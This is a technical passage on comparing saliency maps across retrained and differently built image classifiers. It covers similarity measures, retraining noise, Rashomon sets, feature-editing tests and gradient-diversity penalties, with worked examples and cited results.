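It is useful to cluster the maps as well as average them, because the clusters can reveal groups of images that the mean has merged. The AGOP is worth adding when signed scores might cancel when averaged, and an optimised image may suggest a feature that none of the probe images contain.

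| Summary | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean map | The average direction of each pixel's effect | Effects that cancel, features that move, differences between groups of images |
| Mean score inside a mask | The importance of a chosen part, wherever it appears | Everything outside the mask, and which property of the part matters |
| AGOP | The strength of effects whose sign varies, and which pixels act together | Whether an effect always has the same sign, and which images it came from |
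| Clusters of maps | Different patterns of evidence, and the images that show each one | Rare groups, and the identity of a feature that changes position |
| Akhtar and Jalwana's picture | A pattern that moves many images towards a class | Other patterns that would do the same, and how often the network uses this one |
| Optimised class image | A pattern that strongly raises the logit | Alternative patterns, and how the network processes real photographs |

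## Comparing two networks on the same images

A similarity score between two networks' saliency maps is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of retrained copies are. Suppose two bird classifiers with different architectures produce gradient maps with an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 on the same photographs. Two copies of the same classifier, trained from different random seeds, might produce maps that are no more similar.

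### The protocol

Let A and B be two kinds of network, which may differ in architecture, loss or training data.

1. Fix the probe images, the target output and the attribution method with all its settings, and use them for every network.
2. Train several copies of A and several copies of B. Give each copy its own seed for everything that training leaves to chance, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.
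3. For each image and each pair of copies, measure the similarity of the two maps.
4. Average the results over the images, separately for pairs of A copies, pairs of B copies and mixed pairs. Call these averages $W_A$, $W_B$ and $C_{AB}$.
5. Compare $C_{AB}$ with $W_A$ and $W_B$.

If maps from copies of A resemble maps from copies of B about as closely as they resemble maps from other copies of A, retraining alone could explain the disagreement. If the similarity between A and B, $C_{AB}$, is clearly lower than the similarity among copies of A, the maps depend on something that differs between the two networks. Measuring similarity image by image matters because averaging the maps first can hide differences. The spread of similarity across images is also useful, since two networks may agree on most photographs and disagree on one group.

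A permutation test shows whether a gap could be due to chance. It pools all the copies, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as in the real split. With three copies of each network, there are only 10 different splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With five, there are 126 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.008. Adding photographs doesn't lower this minimum, because all the maps still come from the same few networks.

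Someone with only one copy of each network can still learn something from a high similarity. A low one is ambiguous.

### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Cosine similarity treats the maps $a$ and $b$ as two long lists of scores:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each map's own mean, and the rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Two other measures use only the sets $T_a$ and $T_b$ of the $k$ highest-scored pixels. Top-k overlap is the share of these pixels that the maps have in common, and intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the common pixels by all pixels that are in either set:

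$$O = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{|T_a \cup T_b|} = \frac{O}{2 - O}$$

The last step holds because the union contains $2k - Ok$ pixels.

These measures can disagree sharply. For example, in the four-pixel maps $(9, 2, 1, 0)$ and $(9, 0, 1, 2)$, the first pixel has most of the total score, but the order of the other three is reversed.

| Measure | Value for the two maps | Level for unrelated maps |
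|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.95 | 0 for signed noise |
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.20 | 0 |
| Overlap of the top 2 pixels | 0.50 | $q$, the share of pixels selected |
| IoU of the top 2 pixels | 0.33 | about $q/(2-q)$ |

The chance level for overlap is $q$ because a random set of a fraction $q$ of all pixels includes each top pixel of one map with probability $q$. In the example, $q$ is 0.5, so the overlap of 0.50 is no better than chance. For the top 5%, 10% and 25% of pixels in a full-sized map, the chance levels for IoU are 0.026, 0.053 and 0.143.

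Cosine similarity can overstate how alike two maps are if they contain absolute values. Two maps of unrelated, normally distributed noise have an expected cosine of 0, but their absolute values have an expected cosine of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ because no score is negative. The Pearson correlation avoids this problem.

Overlap is easier to read after rescaling it to $(O - q)/(1 - q)$, which is 0 for random pixels and 1 for identical sets. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, used a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, for models that explain a car's actions from a graph of the objects around it:

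$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of features on which the models agree, including those no model selects, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For two maps, kappa equals the rescaled overlap as long as $P_e$ reflects the share of pixels selected. Spieker and colleagues describe their chance term as following a uniform distribution. If that means treating "relevant" and "not relevant" as equally likely, the formula is unsuitable for pixel maps. Two random selections of 5% of pixels agree on 90.5% of all pixels, nearly all of which neither selects, and with $P_e = 0.5$ their kappa would be 0.81.

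### Stricter controls than random pixels

Two networks' saliency maps can overlap more than randomly chosen pixels would, even if the networks use different features of the same object, such as a bird's beak and its feet. Suppose the bird fills 20% of a photograph, and each network's top 5% of pixels fall at random places inside it. The expected overlap is then $0.05/0.20 = 25\%$ and the IoU is about 0.14, more than five times the value for pixels chosen at random from the whole photograph.

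High overlap is also more likely to occur by chance when maps are smooth, because neighbouring pixels have similar scores and a map contains far fewer independent values than pixels. In a 224 by 224 map with independent pixels, two random selections of 5% of the pixels overlap by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. A Grad-CAM map may have just 49 cells before software enlarges it. Two random selections of 2 cells overlap by 4% on average, but the overlap is zero in 92% of cases and at least half in the other 8%. For such maps, a high overlap on a single image is therefore weak evidence that the two networks' maps agree beyond chance.

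Two controls deal with these problems in different ways:

- **Mismatched images.** Compare A's map of one photograph with B's map of another. This keeps the smoothness of the maps and the tendency of photographers to put the subject in the centre, but removes the shared content.
- **Untrained networks.** Compare maps of the same photograph from untrained copies of A and B. This keeps the photograph's edges and bright areas, but removes everything that comes from training.

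Saliency maps from a trained network and an untrained one can have a similarity well above zero. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that masks out all but the pixels sufficient for a network, and tests it on 100 ImageNet photographs with a pretrained network and a fully randomised one. The two networks' masks had a Pearson correlation of 0.28, a cosine of 0.36 and an IoU of 0.04. The IoU used a fixed score threshold, not a fixed share of pixels, so its chance level is not 0.026. With this method, a cosine of 0.36 between two trained networks would therefore be weak evidence that they had learned similar features.

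Comparing a trained network with an untrained one may still be too weak a test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far the dimensions of one network's internal representation recur in other networks. Untrained networks shared dimensions with one another far more than expected by chance, and these dimensions differed strongly from those of trained networks. The study examined representations, not saliency maps, but its results are a reason to compare untrained networks with each other.

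### How much the maps change with retraining

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured this change with a classifier. They trained networks of the same architecture with different seeds, data orders and dropout rates, and computed SHAP and integrated-gradients maps. (Dropout switches off random units during training.) Then they trained a logistic regression to tell which of two networks had produced a map. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two networks' maps is

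$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. In networks that diagnosed fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, average consistency was 0.33 for SHAP maps and 0.17 for integrated gradients. It was 0 for SHAP maps of ResNet18 networks trained on handwritten digits. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose training problem has no separate local optima, reached 0.94 on the digits.

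Watson and colleagues' measure can't establish their conclusion that the retrained networks learned different features, because a classifier can use tiny but systematic differences to tell the networks' maps apart. In the earlier example of network fingerprints, two maps had a correlation of 0.99 and were still easy to tell apart. Consistency can therefore be 0 even when the maps are nearly identical.

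Woerl and colleagues measured the size of the differences instead. For each image, they computed the mean map $\mu$ over retrained networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score around it. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. An SNR below 1 means that the variation between networks is larger than the map they have in common.

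The SNR also gives the approximate cosine to expect between two copies. Write their maps as $a = \mu + \epsilon_a$ and $b = \mu + \epsilon_b$, where the deviations are independent and average to zero. The product $a \cdot b$ is then $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ on average, while the squared length of each map is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$ on average. Dividing gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(a, b)] \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

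Woerl and colleagues trained 30 networks per architecture on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. The ResNet18 networks all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. The first three columns of numbers show the mean SNR, and the last shows the formula's result for ResNet18.

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Expected cosine, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
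| Input gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.13 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 | 0.85 |

(DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline image.)

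Two equally good ResNet18 networks therefore have gradient maps with an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.26. The differences go beyond fine speckle. In examples that the researchers picked for their variability, the highlighted areas sometimes differed completely, and for one photograph of a golf ball they hardly overlapped. The SNR varied between classes but was not correlated with prediction quality, so choosing confidently classified images would not solve the problem.

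Calling this variation "noise" can be misleading, because some of it may come from copies that use different features. Woerl and colleagues suspect that both these differences and background noise contribute.

"Signal" can mislead too, because it covers anything that recurs, including edges in the photograph that an untrained network would also mark. Top-layer Grad-CAM has the highest SNR, but its maps are coarse, and its usual final ReLU removes negative scores. Two unrelated noise maps have an expected cosine similarity of 0.32 after a ReLU, so part of Grad-CAM's high SNR may have nothing to do with learning. SHAP's low SNR doesn't make it a bad method. Woerl and colleagues suggest that a method that describes each network more specifically could also show more of the influence of that network's initial weights.

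The estimates are also slightly too high, because a mean over 30 networks still contains a thirtieth of the noise variance. Maps with nothing in common would therefore have a measured SNR of about $1/\sqrt{30} = 0.18$. Subtracting this contribution lowers the expected cosine from 0.26 to 0.24 for gradients and from 0.13 to 0.10 for SHAP.

### What makes the maps more or less stable

Woerl and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, to find out how the architecture affects the noise. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of channels from 4 to 128, and added or removed ReLUs and max-pooling. They trained 20 networks for each combination.

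The SNR of the gradient maps fell with more layers and rose with more channels, roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, which would fit averaging over many paths through the network. Adding nonlinearity, either ReLUs or max-pooling, had the largest effect and lowered the SNR markedly. The most stable networks were linear ones whose training problem was convex, meaning it had no separate local optima. This agrees with the stability of the support vector machines in the earlier study.

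The effect of depth varies by method. On Imagenette, going from ResNet18 to ResNet101 lowered the SNR of the gradient from 0.589 to 0.444 but raised that of top-layer Grad-CAM from 2.363 to 3.171. The noise therefore has to be measured with the same architecture and method as the comparison.

The training recipe also affects the SNR, which was 0.79 for ResNet18 gradients with a slower, more conventional optimiser. In another experiment, the SNR was 0.694 when the initial weights varied and 0.830 when every network started from the same weights. By the formula, starting from the same weights raises the expected cosine only from 0.33 to 0.41, so most of the disagreement remains. Copies that differ only in the order of their training data would understate the full variation, but not by much in this case.

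### Correcting a comparison for retraining noise

Noise within each kind of network limits how similar their maps can be. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean maps of A and B, the same reasoning as before gives

$$C_{AB} \approx \sqrt{W_A W_B}\,\cos(\mu_A, \mu_B)$$

For gradients on Imagenette, the within-network cosine is about 0.26 for ResNet18 and 0.16 for ResNet101. The expected cosine between the two architectures is then at most $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.16} \approx 0.2$, even if their mean maps point in the same direction. The mean maps of the two bird classifiers could likewise be aligned, despite the classifiers' cosine of 0.2. Wang, Siskind and Wang found that the average gradients of networks with different widths and depths are closely aligned, which is also compatible with low similarity between individual networks.

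Dividing $C_{AB}$ by $\sqrt{W_A W_B}$ estimates the similarity between the mean maps. If $C_{AB}$ were 0.10 in this example, the estimate would be about 0.5, which would suggest a real difference. The correction is useless when the within-network similarity is close to zero, because it then divides one noisy number by another.

This can happen in practice. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, compared flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows that of real fly brains, with convolutional networks trained on the same task of estimating motion in video. Input gradients from the two families had a mean cosine of −0.005, which on its own might suggest that they rely on entirely different features. But convolutional networks of the same size, trained from different seeds, had a mean cosine of −0.08 with each other. The flyvis models had 0.14. Since the convolutional copies don't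 agree even among themselves, the value near zero between the families says nothing about whether they use the same features. (The analysis included only six convolutional networks, two of each size, and none of the networks was an image classifier.)

Averaging the maps of several copies reduces the noise. With $n$ copies in each average, the expected cosine between two independent averages of the same kind of network is

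$$\frac{n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1 + n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}$$

For ResNet18 gradients, this is 0.63 with 5 copies and 0.90 with 26. SHAP would need about 60 copies to reach 0.90. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging over tens of networks when the goal is to learn about the data, and note that averaging over 50 increases the signal-to-noise ratio about sevenfold.

A saliency map averaged over several copies of a network may not describe any one of them. If half the copies of a bird classifier use the beak and the other half use the tail, the average map highlights both. Publishing the standard deviation of each pixel's score across the copies, or how often the pixel is among the k highest-scoring, would reveal such a split.

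### Comparing networks with equal accuracy

A less accurate network may produce different maps simply because it has learned less. It is therefore best to compare copies from a Rashomon set. For a pool $F$ of trained networks and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f \in F : \mathrm{Acc}(f) \geq \mathrm{Acc}_{\max} - \varepsilon\}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\max}$ is the accuracy of the best network in the pool. The size of the set can depend strongly on the kind of model. With a tolerance of 5%, Spieker and colleagues kept all 100 of their decision-tree models but only 32 of their 116 graph neural networks.

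Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used this definition to separate three sources of randomness. They trained three pools of 100 networks, each varying one source (the initial weights, the order of the training data or the random choices in dropout), and a fourth pool varying all three. They used fully connected networks for three tabular datasets and ResNet-20 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each pair of networks in the Rashomon set, they computed the top-k overlap of gradient, integrated-gradients, occlusion and LRP maps, but only for inputs that both networks assigned to the same class.

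Networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, at least two networks in a pool assigned different classes to up to about half of the test images, although average accuracy was between 85.7% and 86.8% in every pool. If each map explains its own network's predicted class, maps for these images differ in target class as well as network. Fixing the target class in advance avoids this, but it is still useful to report separately the images on which the predictions differ.

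Varying the initial weights generally lowered overlap more than varying the data order or dropout. Overlap was similarly low in the pool where everything varied. The differences between these sources of variation were smaller on the image datasets, which fits the modest effect of fixing the initial weights in the experiments by Woerl and colleagues. The smaller differences could be due to the images or to the architecture, since the tabular and image experiments differed in both.

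Apicella and colleagues suggest that incidental agreement may also play a part. The top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 of its 3,072 values, compared with only a handful in a tabular dataset, and they argue that this makes overlap by chance more likely. The chance formula doesn't support this argument. For random maps, the expected overlap is 10% in both cases, because it depends on the share of values selected and not on their number. What changes is the spread:

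| Data | Values selected | Expected overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 307 of 3,072 | 10% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 8 by 8 digits (treated as tabular) | 6 of 64 | 9% | 11 percentage points |

Top-k overlap measures how many top values two maps share, not whether they share at least one, which two random CIFAR-10 maps almost certainly will. Incidental agreement may still be higher for images because neighbouring pixels and the three colour values of a pixel tend to have related scores, and both networks receive the same photograph. Untrained networks would be a suitable control for this.

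On the image datasets, overlap stayed almost constant as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. However, high agreement within a pool doesn't show that every accurate classifier would rely on the same features, because a pool contains only the networks that one training procedure tends to produce. Teney and colleagues, for example, needed an extra penalty to get classifiers that used patterns ordinary training ignored.

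### Comparing different architectures

In their study of authenticity ratings, Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten copies of each of six pretrained architectures and measured how similar the maps were for every pair of copies. The table shows the average similarity within each architecture.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU, top 5% | LIME correlation | LIME IoU, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
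| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

(Barlow Twins is a method for training a network without labels, here applied to a ResNet.)

These figures are not comparable with those for fully retrained classifiers, because Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained part of each network (the backbone) and trained only a small add-on that turned its activations into a rating. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer of the backbone, so the channels $A^k$ were identical in all ten copies before pruning, and only their weights $a_k$ could differ. The researchers also pruned unhelpful channels separately for each copy, which adds some variation. A correlation of 0.99 shows that the add-ons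 used the channels in much the same way, but it does not show that retraining the whole network would lead to the same features. Another difference is that the target output was a predicted rating, not a class score.

The comparison between architectures used the average of each image's ten Grad-CAM maps, which removes most of the noise from retraining the add-on. Agreement between architectures was still low to moderate, and the two VGG networks differed most from the others. For pixel masking, a form of occlusion with patches of three sizes, the average correlations between architectures were near zero, except between the two VGG networks, where the average was 0.35.

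The Grad-CAM result is better evidence of a difference between architectures than the pixel-masking result. Pixel masking takes about two hours per image for all 60 copies, so the researchers used only one copy of each architecture and could not measure agreement between copies of the same architecture. The near-zero values for pixel masking might therefore reflect differences between architectures or differences that would also appear between two copies of the same one.

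Similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. The ratings predicted by different copies of EfficientNetB3 had an average correlation of 0.85, but the IoU of their Grad-CAM maps was 0.46. For the VGG networks, the average correlation was 0.84 and the IoU was about 0.8.

Even a clear difference between the maps of two architectures may not reflect learned features, because the architecture can leave its own pattern in the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents gradient-based maps that relate a prediction to individual training images, using two ResNets and a vision transformer. The transformer's maps had a visible grid of 16 by 16 pixel squares, the size of its input patches. Such a grid appears in every copy of the transformer but in no copy of the ResNets, so it makes maps from different architectures less similar without affecting the similarity among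 copies of the same network. Comparing more copies would make the difference more certain but would not show whether learned features caused it.

Attribution methods can also work better on one architecture than on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings of methods based on convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. Methods from the Grad-CAM family were the best at locating objects in convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which combines information from different patches using less computation than standard attention. If a Grad-CAM comparison includes such a network, a reader could mistake a weakness of the method for a difference in features.

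Averaging the scores within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels removes the fine grid, but not other effects of the architecture. If the untrained copies show as large a gap between within-network and between-network similarity as the trained copies do, the architecture alone could explain the gap. Adding occlusion, as recommended earlier, also helps here.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compare networks by how their saliency maps rank whole image regions. They divide each map into regions, rank the regions by mean score, and take each region's median rank over all test images. They correlate these rankings between three networks: the one under examination, one trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. They tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, and report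 that the correlations were stable across random seeds.

Much of this stability probably comes from averaging over pixels and images, which takes less compute than training dozens of copies. This averaging suits faces and scans because each region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. It would have the same weakness as the mean map for ordinary photographs, where objects appear in different positions.

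## Confirming that two networks rely on different features

If the saliency maps of two networks differ by more than retraining noise can explain, the networks may rely on different features, but the maps alone can't confirm it. The direct test is to edit the suspected feature in an image, run both networks on the original and the edited version, and compare how their outputs change. For a network with target output $F$, an image $x$ and an edited version $x'$, the effect of the edit is

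$$\Delta = F(x) - F(x')$$

If only network A uses a bird's beak, changing the beak should change A's output and leave B's nearly the same.

### Removing, swapping or adding a feature

Removing the beak means covering it with a filler, as in occlusion. Swapping it for the beak of another species leaves no covered patch in the image, and the new beak is evidence for a different class. Adding the beak means pasting it into images that lack it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a different feature, pasting the source tag from the horse photographs onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

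Removing a feature and adding it can give different answers, so it is worth doing both. For a network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, removing $x_1$ from the image $(3, 3)$ leaves the output at 3, but adding it to the blank image $(0, 0)$ raises the output from 0 to 3. A network that computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ needs both features, so adding $x_1$ to the blank image leaves the output at 0, while removing it from $(3, 3)$ lowers the output from 3 to 0.

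The comparison also needs controls. An edit of the same size elsewhere in the image shows how much of the effect comes from the editing itself, and several retrained copies of each network show whether the effect recurs. One network's logits may be twice as large as the other's, so it is better to divide $\Delta$ by the effect of removing the whole bird, or to count how often the predicted class changes.

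An influential early version of such a test used images whose shape and texture point to different classes. A well-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. If a network classifies it as an elephant, texture outweighed shape. Networks can then be compared by how often they classify such images by shape. This measures only which cue prevails when the two conflict, so a network that follows texture may still use shape when the texture is uninformative.

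Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a swap test on images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. After training, Yunis replaced one half of each image with the corresponding half of an image from the other class, kept the original label and measured the error. For an ordinarily trained network, swapping the digits raised the error to nearly 100% and swapping the photographs barely changed it, which shows that the network was using only the digit.

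Yunis then trained more networks in rounds, each time blocking the main directions in the weights of the earlier networks. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 60%. With two classes, an error above 50% after a swap means the output follows the swapped half in most cases. The swaps therefore show, without a saliency map, that the early and late networks rely on different features.

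### When the maps and the reactions disagree

Two examples with invented numbers show how such tests can overturn a comparison of maps. In both, a positive output means "gull".

In the first example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how yellow two neighbouring pixels on the beak are. Every beak in the data has a uniform colour, so $x_1 = x_2$ in all photographs. Network A computes $4x_1 - 2$ and network B computes $4x_2 - 2$. Their gradient maps are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, with a cosine similarity of 0. Both networks output 1.6 for a yellow beak, $(0.9, 0.9)$, and −1.6 after an edit turns the beak grey, $(0.1, 0.1)$. Both therefore rely on the beak being yellow, even though their gradient maps highlight different pixels.

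Recolouring only one of the pixels would make the networks' outputs differ, because $(0.1, 0.9)$ gives −1.6 for A and 1.6 for B. However, no bird in the data has such a beak, and a learned feature is a pattern in the data. An edit should therefore change the whole feature in a way that could occur in a real photograph.

The second example reuses the earlier edge and brightness detectors, but $p$ and $q$ are now neighbouring pixels on a striped throat. Network A computes $4(p - q)$ and network B computes $4(p + q) - 4$, so both saliency maps are $(4, 4)$ if the signs are dropped.

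| Edit to the throat | $(p, q)$ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(0.9, 0.5)$ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Black out | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | −4 |
| Smooth the stripes | $(0.7, 0.7)$ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Darken evenly | $(0.6, 0.2)$ | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Blacking out the throat lowers both outputs, which confirms only that both networks use the throat, as the maps already suggested. The other two edits change one property at a time and show that A uses the stripes and B uses the brightness.

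These edits require someone to name a feature first. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe an intervention that doesn't. Let $P$ be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input, and let $P_\perp$ keep all the others. Mixing two images $x$ and $x'$ then gives a test of whether the network depends only on the directions in $P$:

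$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

If this holds for all pairs of images, the output always follows the image that supplied those few directions. Morwani and colleagues found this kind of dependence in networks with one hidden layer, on Imagenette and on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. A second network trained only on $P_\perp x$ still reached high accuracy, so the first network had left useful features unused.

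One could use the same mixtures to compare two networks. If A's output on a mixture matches its output on $x$, but B's matches its output on $x'$, the networks depend on different directions, though not necessarily on different features. In the beak example, $P$ for network A keeps only the first pixel, and mixing a yellow beak with a grey one gives $(0.9, 0.1)$, a beak that never occurs. The two networks give different outputs for it even though both rely on the colour of the beak.

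### Training networks to have dissimilar gradients

Some researchers go beyond comparing networks' input gradients and train the networks to have dissimilar ones, hoping they will then use different features. This practice relies heavily on the assumption that dissimilar gradients indicate different features. Researchers can test that assumption by checking afterwards which features the networks use.

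Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, define two models $f$ and $g$ as locally independent at $x$ if moving $x$ slightly in the direction that raises $g$ fastest leaves $f$ unchanged. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of $g$,

$$f(x + \varepsilon \nabla g) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla g$$

which is zero when the gradients are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. During training, a penalty on $\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g)$ pushes each pair of models towards this condition. The cosine also has a statistical meaning. If one adds a little random noise to every input value, the resulting changes in the two outputs have a correlation equal to the cosine of the gradients. For the two bird classifiers with a cosine of 0.2, the changes in one output would therefore account for only 4% of the variance of the changes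 in the other.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on tabular data, not images. In one experiment, they trained models on the half of the data closest to the origin and tested them on the rest. On radar measurements of the ionosphere, the ensemble of penalised models had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for an ensemble whose models differed only in their random seeds. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.2 in the penalised ensemble and about 1 in the other. So models with dissimilar gradients can also behave differently away from the training data.

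The link was weaker in a dataset of more than a million hospital visits, where the models predicted whether the patient would die. The penalty lowered the average squared cosine from 0.9 to 0.3, but the correlation between errors fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. In a smaller version of the task, two penalised models divided several of the main inputs between them. These inputs included blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which are both high in kidney failure, so models that use different blood tests can have very different gradients and still detect the same illness.

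Teney and colleagues applied a similar penalty to images in their four-block experiment. They trained $n$ classifiers at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathrm{loss}(f_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla f_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla f_j(x_k)$$

where $k$ runs over the training images, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each gradient is that of the top class's score. Their rationale uses a Taylor expansion around a training image $x_k$:

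$$f_i(x) \approx f_i(x_k) + (x - x_k) \cdot \nabla f_i(x_k)$$

All the classifiers fit the training images, so the first term is about the same for each. If the gradients differ, the second term makes the predictions diverge as $x$ moves away from $x_k$. The classifiers will therefore disagree on some inputs, but those inputs may not resemble photographs.

After ordinary training, accuracy had been at chance on every block except the digit. With 32 classifiers and the penalty, the best classifier for each block reached 81.8% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing, and 61.1% on cars and trucks. Networks trained with only one informative block reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%, so the penalised classifiers had learned a large part of the useful information in these blocks. Each classifier was typically good at only one block. The best classifiers were chosen with the help of the test labels, which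 would overstate their accuracy in practice but is reasonable for checking whether any classifier used a block at all.

Their results on ordinary pictures are weaker evidence about saliency maps. In one dataset, the task was to recognise activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on climbing on rock. The best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but penalising the size of the gradients, without comparing classifiers, gave 67.0%. In another, the classifiers were trained on cartoons, photographs and sketches and tested on paintings, and the best improved from 85.7% to 86.8%. In both cases the classifiers shared a pretrained ResNet, and the penalty compared gradients with respect to its final features. These features have no positions in the image, so the classifiers could still have had similar pixel maps.

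### Orthogonal gradients on the same object

The main objection to the penalty is that images have far more pixels than meaningful ways to vary. A beak that covers 1,000 pixels has 3,000 colour values, so up to 3,000 gradients can be mutually orthogonal while lying entirely within the beak. Two random directions in a photograph with 150,528 values are already nearly orthogonal, because their cosine has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.003$.

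Ross and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their appendix, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* illustrates it with data that lie on a line in a plane. Two linear classifiers can have orthogonal weights and still divide the line at the same point, so they make the same decision for every real input. The photographs in the beak example also all lie on a line, $x_1 = x_2$.

Teney and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained classifiers one after another instead of all at once. Each new classifier used another pixel of the same handwritten digit, and none switched to a different block, even after they had trained a very large number of classifiers. The gradient maps differed even though all the classifiers relied on the same object.

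*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022), a follow-up, measured how much the problem matters. The table shows the accuracy of the best network for each block; chance is 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 8 networks | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Cosine penalty, 8 networks | 99.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
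| Dot-product penalty, 8 networks | 99.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
| Cosine penalty, 1,024 networks | 99.5 | 58.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 71.9 |
| Dot-product penalty, 128 networks | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Cosine penalty and realistic gradients, 8 networks | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| One informative block (upper limit) | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

The second row is the clearest evidence against the proxy. The penalty made the gradients of eight networks differ, but the accuracies show that all eight still depended on the digit. Their gradients highlighted only one or a few pixels. Someone comparing only the maps would have concluded that the networks used eight different strategies. The outcome also seems to depend on training details, since the 2021 paper reported an average of 73.7% for eight classifiers with the dot-product penalty, against 64.2% here.

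The sixth row adds a second penalty, which measures how far a gradient is from the nearest realistic direction:

$$\lVert \mathrm{proj}(\nabla f) - \nabla f \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real images vary. In the beak example, the gradient $(4, 0)$ has the projection $(2, 2)$, which leaves a remainder of $(2, -2)$ and a penalty of $2^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$. A network that computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$ gives the same outputs on real beaks as the network with gradient $(4, 0)$, but has no penalty. If both networks compute this, however, their gradients are identical and the cosine penalty is at its maximum. To keep both penalties low, at least one network has to use something other than the beak.

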